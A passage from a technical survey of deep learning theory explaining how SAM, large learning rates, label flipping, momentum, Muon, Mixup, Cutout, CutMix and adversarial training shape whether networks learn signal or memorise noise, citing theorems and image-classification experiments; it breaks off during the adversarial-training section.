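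SAM works by switching off filters that would memorise noise. Suppose a positive filter has a positive inner product with the noise ξ of a positive example. Moving the filter towards ξ would reduce the loss, so SAM's uphill step moves it away from ξ. If the loss derivatives are similar, a rough calculation shows that the inner product falls by about τσ_p√d/√(Bm), where B is the batch size. For B = 20, m = 10, d = 10,000, σ_p = 1 and τ = 0.2, it falls by 1.4. With starting weights of standard deviation 0.005, the typical inner product is 0.5, so it becomes negative at the shifted point. The ReLU is flat there, so the filter receives no update towards ξ.

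The uphill step can't stop the network learning the signal in the same way. Every filter responds to either μ or −μ, and correctly labelled examples of both kinds move it in the useful direction. Chen and colleagues prove that the signal coefficient reaches order one during the SAM phase while the noise coefficients stay below a constant. SGD then fits the remaining examples, including those with flipped labels.

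In simulations with 20 correctly labelled examples, dimensions from 1,000 to 20,000 and signal lengths from 0 to 10, SAM had low test error over a wider range of settings than gradient descent. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet reached 76.4% accuracy without SAM. With τ = 0.02, it reached 77.1% when SAM started after 10% of training and 76.6% when SAM started after 90%, so an earlier start helped more, as the theory suggests. With τ = 0.05, there was no gain at any starting point. A more direct test of the theory would use SAM early and then switch it off, as in the theorem.

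On CIFAR-10, SAM raised a wide ResNet's accuracy from 96.69% to 97.19% on clean images, and from 79.50% to 80.37% on images with added Gaussian noise of variance 1. SAM removed about 15% of the errors on the clean images but only 4% on the noisy ones, so this experiment does not show that SAM becomes more useful as the signal-to-noise ratio falls.

### Large learning rates

A large learning rate can make a network learn a weak signal that it would otherwise miss because of a stronger one. *Benign Oscillation of Stochastic Gradient Descent with Large Learning Rates* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends the signal-noise data model so that every example contains a weak signal v and most also contain a stronger signal u. In photographs, v could be the shape of an object and u its usual background. A network that has learned only u does no better than chance on examples without it.

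Their network uses the squared ReLU, max(0, z)², and the squared loss (f − y)²/2, and it trains on one example at a time. Let e = 1 − y·f be the error on an example that contains both signals. One step multiplies an active filter's inner products with the two signals by

1 + c·e for u, with c = 2η‖u‖²/m

1 + c′·e for v, with c′ = 2η‖v‖²/m

With a small learning rate, the network uses u to fit the example, and the error goes to zero while the inner product with v is still close to its starting value. With a large learning rate, the output keeps overshooting its target.

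The simulation by Lu and colleagues used η = 1.2, m = 8, ‖u‖ = 2 and ‖v‖ = 0.4, which gives c = 1.2 and c′ = 0.048. If u determines almost all of the output, these update rules make y·f alternate between about 0.53 and 1.30. The inner product with u rises by 56% and then falls by 36%, returning to its starting value. The errors at these two steps are +0.47 and −0.30. Their sum is positive, so the inner product with v grows by about 0.8% every two steps and doubles in about 180 steps.

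According to the theorem, the network at some point learns the weak signal to a constant level for at least one of the two classes. The theorem requires n‖v‖² to be at least of order σ_p²d, up to logarithms, and v to be at most a hundredth as long as u. It also assumes, without proof, that the output on examples containing u is always at least 0.2 away from its target.

The stated range of learning rates, from m/(4‖u‖²) to 2m/(5‖u‖²), does not seem to allow lasting oscillation. By the update rule above, lasting oscillation needs c > 1, which means η > m/(2‖u‖²), so the range appears to be too low by a factor of two. Doubling it would give a range of 1.0 to 1.6 in the simulation, which includes the value used.

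Test accuracy in the simulation was 99.38% with η = 1.2 and 93.75% with η = 0.1. Over five runs with 32 test examples each, the larger learning rate made one error and the smaller made ten. Only 20 of the 160 test examples lacked u, and guessing on those would give ten errors on average. The result fits the theory, but the samples are very small.

Lu and colleagues say that the same argument applies to the original two-patch data, with strong noise in place of u, but they do not prove this. Simulations by Chen and colleagues give some support. Raising gradient descent's learning rate from 0.01 to 0.1 or 1 widened the range of settings with low test error, though it was still narrower than SAM's.

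### Deliberate label noise

In *How Does Label Noise Gradient Descent Improve Generalization*, Huang, Han and colleagues (2025) flip each training label with probability p and draw new flips at every step. Because the flips keep changing, the network can't memorise them the way it can memorise a wrong label that stays in the dataset.

The analysis uses the standard two-patch data with the squared ReLU, for which gradient descent learns the noise first when n·SNR² is well below 1. In that regime, gradient descent provably fits the training data but has a test error of at least 0.24. With label flips, the training loss stays at a constant level, but the test error is at most 2·exp(−Cd/n²) for some constant C. The flip rate must be below a small constant and above roughly log d/√(mn), and d must exceed n² by logarithmic factors.

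The flips stop noise memorisation from growing. In ordinary training, example i pushes the filters with strength g_i, the loss derivative from the earlier sections. A flipped label pushes them the other way with strength 1 − g_i. The average push is therefore

(1 − p)·g_i − p·(1 − g_i) = g_i − p

Memorisation levels off when g_i falls to p, which for p = 0.1 happens when the output on the example is about 2.2. Huang and colleagues prove that the noise coefficients then fluctuate around a constant level while the signal coefficient keeps growing exponentially.

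A slightly positive average push seems to explain why the signal keeps growing with large learning rates. An average of zero would stop it. The average must be positive for the noise inner product to stay level, because each step multiplies that inner product by a factor above or below 1. The signal is in every example and accumulates this small excess. But the excess is proportional to the step size, so the signal would stall with very small steps. The theorem sets no lower limit on the step size, and this calculation suggests that it needs one.

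The main simulation does not settle this, because its step size of 0.5 is about 250 times the theorem's upper limit of 1/(σ_p²d), ignoring logarithms. With 200 examples, 2,000 dimensions and p = 0.1, gradient descent reached almost zero training loss but generalised poorly. With label flips, the training loss fluctuated around 0.5 and test accuracy rose steadily.

Huang and colleagues added noise to the fine detail of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and trained a VGG-16 network on them. As the theory predicts, flipping 20% of the labels at each step improved test accuracy at every noise level, and improved it more when the noise was stronger. They compared this only with plain gradient descent, so the experiment does not show whether label flipping works better than other ways of limiting overfitting, such as weight decay or early stopping.

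Label flips need no extra gradient computations, and their theorem does not require the signal length to exceed a constant multiple of σ_p, whereas SAM's does. But the two proofs use different activation functions, so they do not show which method tolerates weaker signals.

### Momentum

*Towards understanding how momentum improves generalization in deep learning* shows that momentum can help a network classify examples with a weak signal. In its data model, all examples share one signal direction, but the signal is about √d times longer in most examples than in the remaining few. Each example also has one or more patches of Gaussian noise. The network cubes each filter's response.

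Suppose the signal has length 10 in strong examples and 0.1 in weak ones. Once a filter's inner product with the unit signal direction reaches 0.1, its response to the signal in a strong example is (10 × 0.1)³ = 1, and the network has begun to fit the strong examples. Its response to the signal in a weak example is (0.1 × 0.1)³, or one millionth. The gradients from the strong examples then shrink, and most of the remaining gradient comes from the noise in the weak examples, so gradient descent memorises that noise.

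With momentum, each update follows a running average that still contains the large early gradients. These point along the signal, so the filter keeps moving in that direction after the strong examples are fitted. In the setting of the proof, the filter's inner product with the signal rises about √d times further than it would without momentum, which is enough to classify the weak examples before the network has memorised their noise.

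The theorem covers full-batch training with a large learning rate and a running average over almost d steps (up to logarithmic factors), far more than the ten or so steps in common use. In the proof, weak examples are also so rare that the training set contains only about log log d of them. The guaranteed difference in test error is therefore no larger than their tiny share of the data.

The paper tested the idea on images by randomly shuffling the colour channels of 10% of CIFAR-10 images and training a VGG-19 network without data augmentation or batch normalisation. Both methods fitted all the training images.

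| Test accuracy | Gradient descent | With momentum |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 68.33% | 79.47% |
| Images with shuffled colours | 34.80% | 53.30% |

Momentum helped more on the shuffled images, as predicted. But these images make up only a tenth of the test set and account for about 2 of the 11 percentage points gained overall. The theory can explain the rest only if many ordinary images also have weak signals. Shuffling an image's colours changes how it looks, which is not the same as weakening its signal.

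The benefit of momentum depends on the data and the training set-up. Momentum gave no consistent gain on purely Gaussian inputs labelled by another network. On ordinary CIFAR-10, it did not help with very small batches, but its advantage grew with batch size. When the network used batch normalisation and data augmentation, momentum gave only a slight advantage, and only at large batch sizes.

### Muon

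Muon treats each layer's weights as a matrix. The singular values of a matrix measure how strongly it acts along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Muon takes the running average of the gradients, M = UΣVᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, and sets all the non-zero ones to 1:

W ← W − η·UVᵀ

Muon moves the weights no faster along a direction with a large gradient than along one with a small gradient. Developers have adopted it for large language models, including DeepSeek-V4, because it trains them quickly.

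Researchers disagree about whether this equal treatment helps a network avoid misleading features. Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) argue in *To Use or not to Use Muon* that it can make a network adopt them. Their theory covers deep linear networks and linear attention, not signal-noise data. In these models, gradient descent learns the components one at a time, starting with the strongest, while a simplified Muon without momentum learns them all at the same speed.

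One experiment tested the full Muon optimiser on handwritten digits, with an added pixel whose position revealed the label during training but which was removed at test time. When the pixel was faint, SGD reached higher test accuracy than Muon because it learned the stronger digit feature first. When the pixel was bright, Muon did better because SGD learned the pixel first. Equal treatment therefore helps when the misleading feature is stronger than the useful one, but not when it is weaker.

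Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, analyse a one-layer classifier whose features have a part shared between classes and a part specific to each class. They prove that, at equal training loss, Muon separates the classes by a larger margin than Adam or gradient descent and spreads information over more directions. In experiments, image classifiers trained with Muon were more accurate on corrupted images than those trained with Adam or SGD, and transferred better to new tasks. Language models trained with Muon likewise did better than those trained with Adam.

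These findings are compatible. Corrupting an image weakens many features at once, so a network that uses many of them should cope better. Removing one misleading pixel tests how much the network depends on that pixel. The groups also interpret representations with many directions differently. Ruan and colleagues treat such a representation as rich, while Dragutinović and colleagues found one in a network that had memorised its training cases and failed on new combinations of them.

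Batch size may explain part of the disagreement. *From Parallel to Sequential* (Jacobs and Burkholz, 2026) proves that gradient noise from small batches can restore strongest-first learning in deep linear matrix factorisation. In this model, Muon without noise uses only the sign of each component's gradient, so gradients of 0.1 and 0.5 have the same effect. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation 1 before taking the sign gives average results of about 0.08 and 0.38, almost in proportion to the original gradients. In vision and language models, smaller batches also gave representations with fewer effective directions. Batch size cannot explain all of the disagreement, because Dragutinović and colleagues saw Muon's disadvantage in experiments that already used batches.

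None of these papers proves a result for Muon on signal-noise data. If the linear results carry over, full-batch Muon would reduce the advantage that a signal gains from appearing in many examples, much as full-batch Adam does.

### Methods and conditions

| Method | Effect on signal and noise learning | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| SAM | Switches off filters that would memorise noise early in training | ReLU; ‖μ‖ above σ_p by a logarithmic factor; suitable τ |
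| Large learning rate | Keeps errors from dying out, so a weak signal continues to grow | Squared ReLU; lasting oscillation, which the proof assumes |
| Fresh label flips | Hold noise memorisation at a constant level while the signal grows | Squared ReLU; small flip rate; d well above n² |
| Momentum | Keeps moving filters along the signal after strong examples are fitted | Strong and weak examples share a signal; large learning rate and long averaging |
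| Muon | Gives strong and weak features equal speed in full-batch linear models | No proof on signal-noise data; small batches can restore strongest-first learning |

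## How do Mixup and other data augmentations help a network learn rare features?

Data augmentation means training a network on altered copies of its examples, such as mirrored or cropped photographs. Shen and colleagues propose that augmentation changes how much each feature contributes to the gradient, so the network can learn features it would otherwise miss. This differs from the common explanation that the network sees more data or learns to ignore irrelevant changes.

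### Why ordinary training misses rare features

In their version of signal-noise data, each example contains one of K features, all of length 1, and a noise vector ξ. Feature k appears in a share ρ_k of the examples. The earlier condition for learning the signal before the noise, n·SNR^q > 1, still applies, but n is now the number of examples that contain the feature. The network therefore learns feature k before the noise if ρ_k·n is well above ‖ξ‖^q.

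Suppose cows face right in 900 of 1,000 examples and left in the other 100. With q = 3 and noise of length 5, a feature has to appear in more than about 125 examples for the network to learn it. The network learns the right-facing feature and fits those 900 examples, whose gradients then shrink. It fits the other 100 by memorising their noise, which it learns faster than the left-facing feature.

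Shen and colleagues prove that, up to the moment the network first fits every training example by a clear margin, its test error is at least about half the share of examples that contain rare features. If half of all examples contain rare features, the error is at least about 25%. They do not rule out the network learning these features later, but the gradients are small by then.

The augmentation in the second theorem turns every feature into every other, as a horizontal flip turns a left-facing cow into a right-facing one. The training set grows to nK examples, and each feature now appears in n of them. The augmentation also rearranges each noise vector into one nearly perpendicular to the original, so each noise vector still occurs only once. The condition for learning each feature becomes n > ‖ξ‖^q. In the cow example, n is 1,000, well above the ‖ξ‖^q of 125, so the network learns both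 features and its test error is close to zero.

More photographs of right-facing cows would not have the same effect, because they would leave the number of left-facing photographs at 100. Shen and colleagues tested this with a small convolutional network on synthetic inputs of 15 pixels, one of which held the signal. They started with a balanced set and added examples whose signal was always at the same pixel. Unless the noise was very strong, the extra examples did not improve accuracy on balanced test data, and sometimes they lowered it.

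The need for augmentation depends on the activation function, as do the thresholds for benign overfitting. A linear predictor that averages all the inputs, each multiplied by its label, learns a feature if ρ_k is above ‖ξ‖²/√(nd). In the cow example with 10 million dimensions, this threshold is 0.025%, which is less than one example in the training set. For the network with cubed activations, the threshold is 12.5%.

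### Experiments with ordinary augmentation

The same argument applies to misleading features. If a pattern appears more often in one class than in the other, the network learns it at a rate proportional to the difference between the two frequencies. Augmentation can slow this learning by spreading the pattern over several positions. Shen and colleagues added a row of random pixels to photographs of cats and dogs, for example in row 9 for cats and row 22 for dogs, and tested the network on photographs without the row. Moving the row up or down by at most two pixels in each epoch improved test accuracy, even though the row stayed in the upper half for cats and the lower half for dogs. Since nothing else in the photographs changed, the improvement cannot have come from general knowledge about images. This is good evidence that augmentation can work by making one feature harder to learn.

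In another experiment, a network trained on 25,000 CIFAR-10 photographs and one fixed, altered copy of each came close to the accuracy of a network trained on 50,000 different photographs. Shen and colleagues think it unlikely that a single copy per photograph teaches the network to ignore shifts, but the network could learn this from all 25,000 pairs together. The result is also consistent with augmentation simply providing more data.

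### Mixup and the linearity explanation

Flips and crops cannot turn a brown cow into a black one. Zou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *The Benefits of Mixup for Feature Learning*, suggest that Mixup helps with rare features of this kind. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two examples and of their labels:

x = λ·x₁ + (1 − λ)·x₂

y = λ·y₁ + (1 − λ)·y₂

With λ = 0.7, Mixup adds 70% of each pixel value in a cat photograph to 30% of the matching value in a dog photograph, and labels the result 70% cat and 30% dog. In practice, λ is usually chosen at random.

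The usual explanation is that Mixup makes a network behave linearly between training examples, which leads to simpler decision boundaries. If that were the whole explanation, it should matter that inputs and labels use the same weight. Zou and colleagues tested this by training ResNet18 and VGG16 on CIFAR-10 with separate weights, λ for the inputs and g for the labels:

| Input weight λ | Label weight g |
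|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary training) | 1 |
| Random between 0.5 and 1 | Equal to λ (standard Mixup) |
| Random between 0.5 and 1 | 1.5 − λ |
| Random between 0.5 and 1 | Random between 0.5 and 1, independent of λ |
| 0.7 | 0.8 |

All four kinds of mixing clearly beat ordinary training, and some of the mismatched versions did as well as standard Mixup or better. The third row is the most informative because it reverses the relation between the weights, so an input that is 90% cat gets a label that is only 60% cat. Linearity therefore cannot fully explain the gain, but it may still contribute, since in every version the example with the larger input weight also has the larger label weight.

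### Two theorems about rare features

In the data model of Zou and colleagues, each example belongs to one of two classes and has several patches. One patch contains a feature. With probability 1 − ρ it is the common feature of the class, v for positive examples and u for negative ones, and with probability ρ it is the rare feature, v′ or u′. Some other patches contain feature noise, a weak copy of a common feature (αv or αu) chosen at random, regardless of the label. The rest contain Gaussian noise. The four features have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other and to the Gaussian noise.

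In the theorems, the fraction of examples with a rare feature (ρ) shrinks as n^(−3/4), where n is the number of training examples. The strength of the feature noise (α) shrinks as 1/n, and the length of the noise vectors grows as n^(1/4). The dimension must be far larger than n⁶. Ignoring constants, a training set of 10,000 examples would have about 10 with a rare feature, noise vectors of length 10, feature noise of strength 0.0001, and more than 10²⁴ dimensions.

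The network squares each filter's response, so during early training every inner product grows by a constant percentage per step. For n = 10,000, the growth rates relative to that of the common feature are:

| | Relative growth rate | Value for n = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Common feature | 1 | 1 |
| Noise of one example | ‖ξ‖²/n | 0.01 |
| Rare feature | ρ | 0.001 |

Ordinary training learns the common features first, then memorises the noise of the rare examples, and leaves the rare features near their starting values. On a new example with a rare feature, the filters respond mainly to the feature noise, because it is a copy of a feature they have learned. The copy matches the wrong class about half of the time, and Zou and colleagues prove that the test error is therefore at least ρ/2.01. The theorem covers only a number of steps proportional to 1/η, up to logarithmic factors, which by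 the rates above is too few for the network to memorise the rare examples. A separate lemma shows that the rare features remain unlearned in longer training.

With Mixup, the test error at some point in training is smaller than any fixed power of 1/n. The absolute improvement over ordinary training is still small, because for n = 10,000 ordinary training has to be wrong on only about 0.05% of new examples. Practitioners see much larger gains from Mixup. Real data may contain many rare features that together make up a large share, as in the theorem of Shen and colleagues, but the Mixup theorem covers only one per class.

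### How the common feature lifts the rare one

When Mixup combines a common example with a rare one, the two features sometimes fall in the same patch, which then contains λv + (1 − λ)v′. With squared activations, a patch p moves a filter w by an amount proportional to ⟨w, p⟩·p. For the mixed patch, the part of this movement along v′ is proportional to

(1 − λ)·[λ·⟨w, v⟩ + (1 − λ)·⟨w, v′⟩]

Let λ = 0.7, and suppose the filter's inner product is 0.1 with v and 0.0001 with v′. The expression then equals about 0.021. A patch with v′ alone would give 0.0001, so the push towards v′ is about 210 times as strong in the mixed patch. As the inner product with v grows, it makes the one with v′ grow too, at a ratio of about ρ, because only a fraction of about ρ of the mixtures combine v with v′.

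Mixup also combines v with the negative class's rare feature u′, which might cause positive filters to learn the wrong feature. Early in training, the pushes toward and away from u′ cancel. An untrained network gives each class a probability of 1/2. If the positive example has weight 0.7, the positive label's share is 0.2 above that prediction, which pushes the filters toward u′. If it has weight 0.3, the share is 0.2 below, which pushes them away equally strongly. When both examples are positive, the push is toward v′ in either order, so mixing with v helps the filters learn v′ but not u′.

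This cancellation also holds when inputs and labels use different weights. With a label weight g, the two differences are g − 1/2 and 1/2 − g, which add up to zero. The mechanism therefore fits the CIFAR-10 experiment with mismatched weights better than the linearity explanation does. In the conference version, Zou and colleagues say that their analysis allows such a mismatch. Their theorem replaces the random λ with a fixed one, and they say that keeping it random would require averaging over its possible values.

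The lift must be large enough for the rare feature to outweigh the feature noise. If x is the filter's inner product with v, its response to the rare feature is about (ρx)² and its response to feature noise is about (αx)². For n = 10,000, the ratio is (ρ/α)² = (0.001/0.0001)² = 100, so the rare feature determines the prediction. By the same estimate, Mixup would fail on a feature whose share of the examples was smaller than α.

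The result also depends on the squared activation. With ReLU, small inner products do not slow growth. By the growth rates above, ordinary training would then raise the rare feature to about a tenth of the level of the memorised noise, far above the feature noise of 0.0001. This rough calculation suggests that a ReLU network could learn these rare features without Mixup. Zou and colleagues say their analysis extends to other powers above 1, which excludes ReLU.

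*Towards Understanding Why Data Augmentation Improves Generalization* (2025) later extended the theory to k classes, where a random partner comes from a different class with probability 1 − 1/k. It proved that, when the noise patches are strong, Mixup-like feature mixing learns features more strongly than ordinary training does.

### Why the benefit comes early

The pushes towards wrong features cancel only while the network's outputs are close to zero. Zou and colleagues therefore analyse Mixup only through this early phase, by the end of which the rare features are already strong enough for low test error. If training then continues on the original examples, the rare features do not shrink, because each rare example pushes the filters of its class further towards its feature. The common features grow faster than before because mixing no longer interferes with them.

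Stopping Mixup too early could still be harmful. As the network's response to the common feature grows after the switch to ordinary training, so does its response to feature noise. In the example with n = 10,000, the proof follows Mixup to a point where the squared inner product with v is at most about 0.1. Ordinary training then raises it to about 1, which cuts the rare feature's advantage over the feature noise from hundredfold to tenfold or less. If the switch came at 0.01, the advantage would be gone.

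Zou and colleagues tested the mechanism on synthetic data with 300 examples, 2,000 dimensions, 10% rare examples and feature noise of strength 0.05. They trained the network with full-batch gradient descent for 20,000 steps. It learned the rare features much more strongly with Mixup than with ordinary training. Turning Mixup off after 10,000 steps did not reduce what the network had learned about rare features, and it strengthened the common ones. The noise had a squared length of 45 and each rare feature appeared in about 15 examples, so the noise grew only about three times as fast as a rare feature. The effect therefore does not require the extreme dimensions in the theorem.

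They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and turned Mixup off after 0, 50, 125 or 150 epochs, or not at all. For a ResNet18 without other augmentation or weight decay, stopping Mixup after 125 epochs gave substantially higher test accuracy than using it throughout. With random crops, flips and weight decay, stopping after 150 epochs beat full Mixup on all four networks tested (LeNet, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet34), most clearly on LeNet and VGG16. Even 50 epochs of Mixup substantially improved test accuracy over ordinary training on LeNet, VGG16 and ResNet18.

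The runs that stopped Mixup after 50 epochs support the theory best, because most of their training happened without it. Stopping after 125 or 150 epochs is late by the theorem's standards. Another possible explanation for the benefit of stopping is that test images are unmixed, so a final period on unmixed images may help by making training more like the test. The learning rate may also play a part, since it dropped tenfold after 100 and 150 epochs, and the last two stopping points fall within or at the start of periods with small steps. None of these runs measured accuracy on images with rare features, where the theory predicts the gain.

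### Midpoint Mixup and equally common features

Mixup can also help when no feature is rare. *Provably Learning Diverse Features in Multi-View Data with Midpoint Mixup* (Chidambaram, Wang and colleagues, 2023) studies data with many classes in which every example contains both features of its class, at varying strengths. Ordinary training typically learns only one of the two, because the feature that starts slightly ahead grows until it can fit the training data by itself. Midpoint Mixup, which always uses λ = 1/2, provably learns both.

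A linear version of the model shows why. Suppose each example of a class is βv₁ + (1 − β)v₂, with β random between 0.1 and 0.9, and the network gives v₁ a score of 10 and v₂ a score of 0. An example with β = 0.9 then scores 9 for its class, and one with β = 0.1 scores 1. Both are classified correctly, so ordinary training changes little. If Mixup averages the first example with one from another class that scores 1 for its own class, the two class scores become 4.5 and 0.5. The network then assigns a probability of about 98% to the first class, although the label is half and half. It predicts the right label for all such pairs only if every example gets the same score for its class, whatever its β, which requires equal scores for v₁ and v₂.

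Chidambaram and colleagues stress that this is not a theorem about test accuracy on the same kind of data, since either feature is enough to classify every example. Learning both pays off when one of them is missing from new data. Their experiments imitate this by attaching to every training image a second image from another class, always the same one for a given class, with random relative brightness. At test time the second image is blank. The table shows test error in percent, averaged over five runs:

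| | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 16.55 | 27.77 | 69.28 |
| Midpoint Mixup | 14.84 | 22.29 | 53.61 |
| Mixup with λ random between 0 and 1 | 9.66 | 18.52 | 53.42 |

The improvement is largest on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, and the theory assumes many classes. On Fashion-MNIST, the difference between Midpoint Mixup and ordinary training is about as large as the variation between runs. Mixup with random λ does best on all three datasets, although the theorem does not cover it. Chidambaram and colleagues chose the midpoint because it simplifies the analysis, and they do not recommend it over standard Mixup.

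Their data contain no Gaussian noise, so the network has nothing random to memorise. Two useful features compete with each other, whereas in the model of Zou and colleagues a rare feature competes with noise.

### Cutout and CutMix

Cutout blanks out a random region of each training image. CutMix fills the region with the same part of another image and mixes the two labels in proportion to the area each image covers. *Provable Benefit of Cutout and CutMix for Feature Learning* (Oh and Yun, 2024) compares both with ordinary training on data whose features have three levels of rarity. Each example has one feature patch, one patch containing strong noise and a weak copy of a common feature, and several background patches with weaker noise.

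The network has one filter of each sign and a smoothed leaky ReLU activation. As before, the number of examples with a feature determines how fast the network learns that feature, and the squared length of the noise determines how fast it learns the noise. The theorems assume large gaps between these speeds.

| Feature | Learning speed | Ordinary training | Cutout | CutMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
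| Common | Faster than strong noise | Learns it | Learns it | Learns it |
| Rare | Between strong and background noise | Guesses | Learns it | Learns it |
| Extremely rare | Slower than background noise | Guesses | Guesses | Learns it |

Even an extremely rare feature has to appear in well over √n training examples, or more than 100 out of 10,000. In the table, "guesses" means that the network mislabels about half of new examples with that feature. These results hold from the point where the network fits the data up to a large polynomial number of steps, so they answer the question about longer training that Shen and colleagues left open.

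Feature noise again causes the guessing. With leaky ReLU, the network's response to a rare feature grows a little, but if its response to the strong noise grows 100 times as fast, the response to the feature is only about 0.01 when the response to the noise reaches 1. A copy of a common feature at a tenth of its normal strength then produces a response of about 0.1, which outweighs the 0.01 and determines the predicted label.

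Cutout helps because some of the altered copies lack the strong noise patch. To fit those copies, the network has to use either the feature or the background noise, and it learns a rare feature faster than background noise. However, it learns an extremely rare feature more slowly than background noise, and Cutout cannot remove all the background patches at once.

CutMix might combine five patches from a positive example with three from a negative one. The label is then 5/8 positive, whichever five patches were used. A network that relied on one patch of each example would often be overconfident, so it can lower the loss by spreading its response over all patches. Oh and Yun prove that at the lowest possible loss, every patch of every training example in a class contributes the same amount to the output, and that gradient descent gets close to this point.

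The network therefore learns even extremely rare features, but it also memorises all the noise. As in benign overfitting, the memorised noise does little harm in high dimension. Oh and Yun caution that memorising noise may hurt performance on real images, and suggest using information about where the important patches are.

Mixup's advantage comes early in training, while CutMix's comes late, when the network approaches this even solution. If both theories are right, turning off Mixup partway through training should be safer than turning off CutMix. The theorems do not rank the two methods, because the Mixup model has only one level of Gaussian noise.

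Simulations with 300 examples and 2,000 dimensions produced the pattern in the table, even though their settings do not follow the assumed order of speeds. The rare features appeared in about 22 examples per class, while the squared length of the background noise was 45, so Cutout should not have learned these features based on speed alone. The theorem's boundary between rare and extremely rare features is therefore only approximate at this size.

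Oh and Yun trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with random crops and flips and reached a test accuracy of 95.16%. Adding Cutout raised it to 96.05%, and adding CutMix instead raised it to 96.29%. To see which images benefited, they trained on a tenth of the training set and examined the errors on the rest, using a published regularity score that is low for irregular images, such as frogs with unusual colours. The misclassified images had an average score of 0.687 for ordinary training, 0.679 for Cutout and 0.670 for CutMix.

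The order agrees with the theory, but the differences are small. Almost any improvement in accuracy would produce them, because a better classifier tends to get the easier images right first. A stronger test would compare networks with the same overall accuracy and check whether those trained with Cutout or CutMix do better on the irregular images.

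## What does adversarial training learn on such data?

Adversarial training, like data augmentation, trains a network on altered copies of its examples, but an algorithm chooses each alteration to raise the network's current loss as much as possible. On signal-noise data, the network stops learning any pattern that the alterations can erase. In some models it learns more robust features instead, and in others it memorises noise. The outcome depends mainly on how much usable signal the alterations leave.

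### Fragile networks and robust overfitting

An adversarial example is an input with a small change, often invisible to people, that makes a network label it wrongly. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst such changes:

min over W of Σ_i max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of loss(f(W, x_i + δ), y_i)

The limit ε applies either to the Euclidean length of the perturbation δ or to the largest change in any one coordinate. The inner maximum is too hard to compute exactly for a deep network, so practitioners approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes several small steps that raise the loss while keeping δ within the limit. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the network still labels correctly after such an attack, and clean accuracy is its accuracy on unchanged inputs.

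Standard training produces networks that are vulnerable to adversarial examples. *Feature Purification* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2020) reports that a ResNet-34 trained this way on CIFAR-10 had clean accuracy above 80% but robust accuracy of 0%. With adversarial training, robust accuracy was above 42% and clean accuracy was above 65%.

In adversarially trained networks, robust test error can rise as training continues. Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) call this robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*. On CIFAR-10, where they allowed each pixel value to change by up to 8/255 of its range, robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first cut in the learning rate, then rose to 51.4% by the end of training, although the robust training loss kept falling. On ImageNet, with a limit of 4/255, it rose from 62.7% to 85.5%. Weight penalties, Cutout and Mixup did no better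 against robust overfitting than stopping training early.

*Towards Understanding Clean Generalization and Robust Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (Li and Li, 2023) points out that clean test accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays above 80% while robust test accuracy is only about 50%. A theory therefore has to explain why overfitting in adversarial training harms robust accuracy much more than clean accuracy.

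### Feature purification

Allen-Zhu and Li, who also introduced the patch structure, proved that standard training can produce a fragile network and adversarial training a robust one on the same data. Their data have no patches. Each input is a sparse combination of d perpendicular unit vectors M₁, …, M_d, plus noise:

x = Σ_j z_j·M_j + ξ

Only about k of the d coefficients z_j are non-zero. The label is the sign of Σ_j w*_j·z_j, where all the weights w*_j have similar sizes. Every M_j therefore carries some information about the label, whereas in the two-patch model a single vector determines it. The network has to detect which few of the M_j are present. The theorem for standard training holds even with unlimited training data, so it does not depend on memorisation.

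After standard training, many filters have the form

w ≈ M_j + (k/d)·Σ_{j′≠j} w*_{j′}·M_{j′}

up to scaling and constants. The sum is what Allen-Zhu and Li call a dense mixture. It arises because the label is correlated, on average, with the direction Σ_j w*_j·M_j, so each gradient step adds a little of that direction to every filter. This happens even to filters that start as pure copies of M_j.

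A rough calculation shows why the mixture matters only under attack. Let d = 10,000 and k = 28, so that each non-zero coefficient is about 0.19 and about 28 filters respond to an input. On a clean input, the mixture changes each response by about k/d, or 0.003, and changes the output, which is about 1, by about 0.08. An adversary can add a perturbation of length 0.19 along the mixture's direction. This changes each response by 0.19·k/√d, or 0.05, and the output by about 1.5, enough to reverse its sign. With pure filters, the same perturbation would change the output by only about 0.05.

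Allen-Zhu and Li prove that standard training brings clean error close to zero while robust error stays close to 100%. The perturbation in their proof does not depend on the trained network, which fits the common observation that adversarial examples made for one network also fool others. Further training on adversarial examples brings robust error close to zero, against every perturbation up to a length slightly below 1/√k, and changes the weights by only a vanishing fraction of their size. Allen-Zhu and Li call this purification because training removes a small part of each filter and keeps the rest.

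This result requires the ReLU, because a filter with a threshold can ignore small responses. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that linear classifiers, low-degree polynomials and the network's neural tangent kernel all have a robust error of nearly one half under perturbations that change each coordinate slightly.

In experiments with AlexNet and ResNet-34, most filters changed little during adversarial training, although they had moved far from their random starting values during standard training. Some similarity is expected because adversarial training began from the standard network's weights. But networks trained this way were no less robust than those that began adversarial training from random weights, so small changes to existing filters appear to be enough to match their robustness.

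### Robust and non-robust features

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* again uses data made of patches, and attributes fragility to non-robust features that are separate from the robust ones. Each class has a robust feature, which is strong but appears in few patches, and a non-robust feature, which is weak but appears in many. In a photograph of a cat, the ears could be the robust feature and a faint texture the non-robust one. The perturbation limit ε is about equal to the non-robust feature's strength and far below the robust feature's.

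In the paper's simulation, one patch contains the robust feature with strength 2, and 15 patches contain the non-robust feature with strength 1. The activation is cubic for small responses, so the growth rates for the robust and non-robust features are in the ratio 2³ = 8 to 15·1³ = 15. If a filter starts equally aligned with both features, its alignment with the robust feature has only about doubled by the time it has fully learned the non-robust one. The network can then fit the training data, and learning nearly stops.

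By the theorem for standard training, the network classifies almost all new inputs correctly. But it misclassifies almost all of them when the weak feature is replaced with that of another class, a change the limit allows.

Adversarial training in this paper perturbs each input with a single gradient step, clipped at ε. The perturbation weakens a feature in proportion to how strongly the network already uses it, so training has two phases:

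1. At first the network's responses are small and so are the perturbations. The network learns the non-robust feature much as in standard training.
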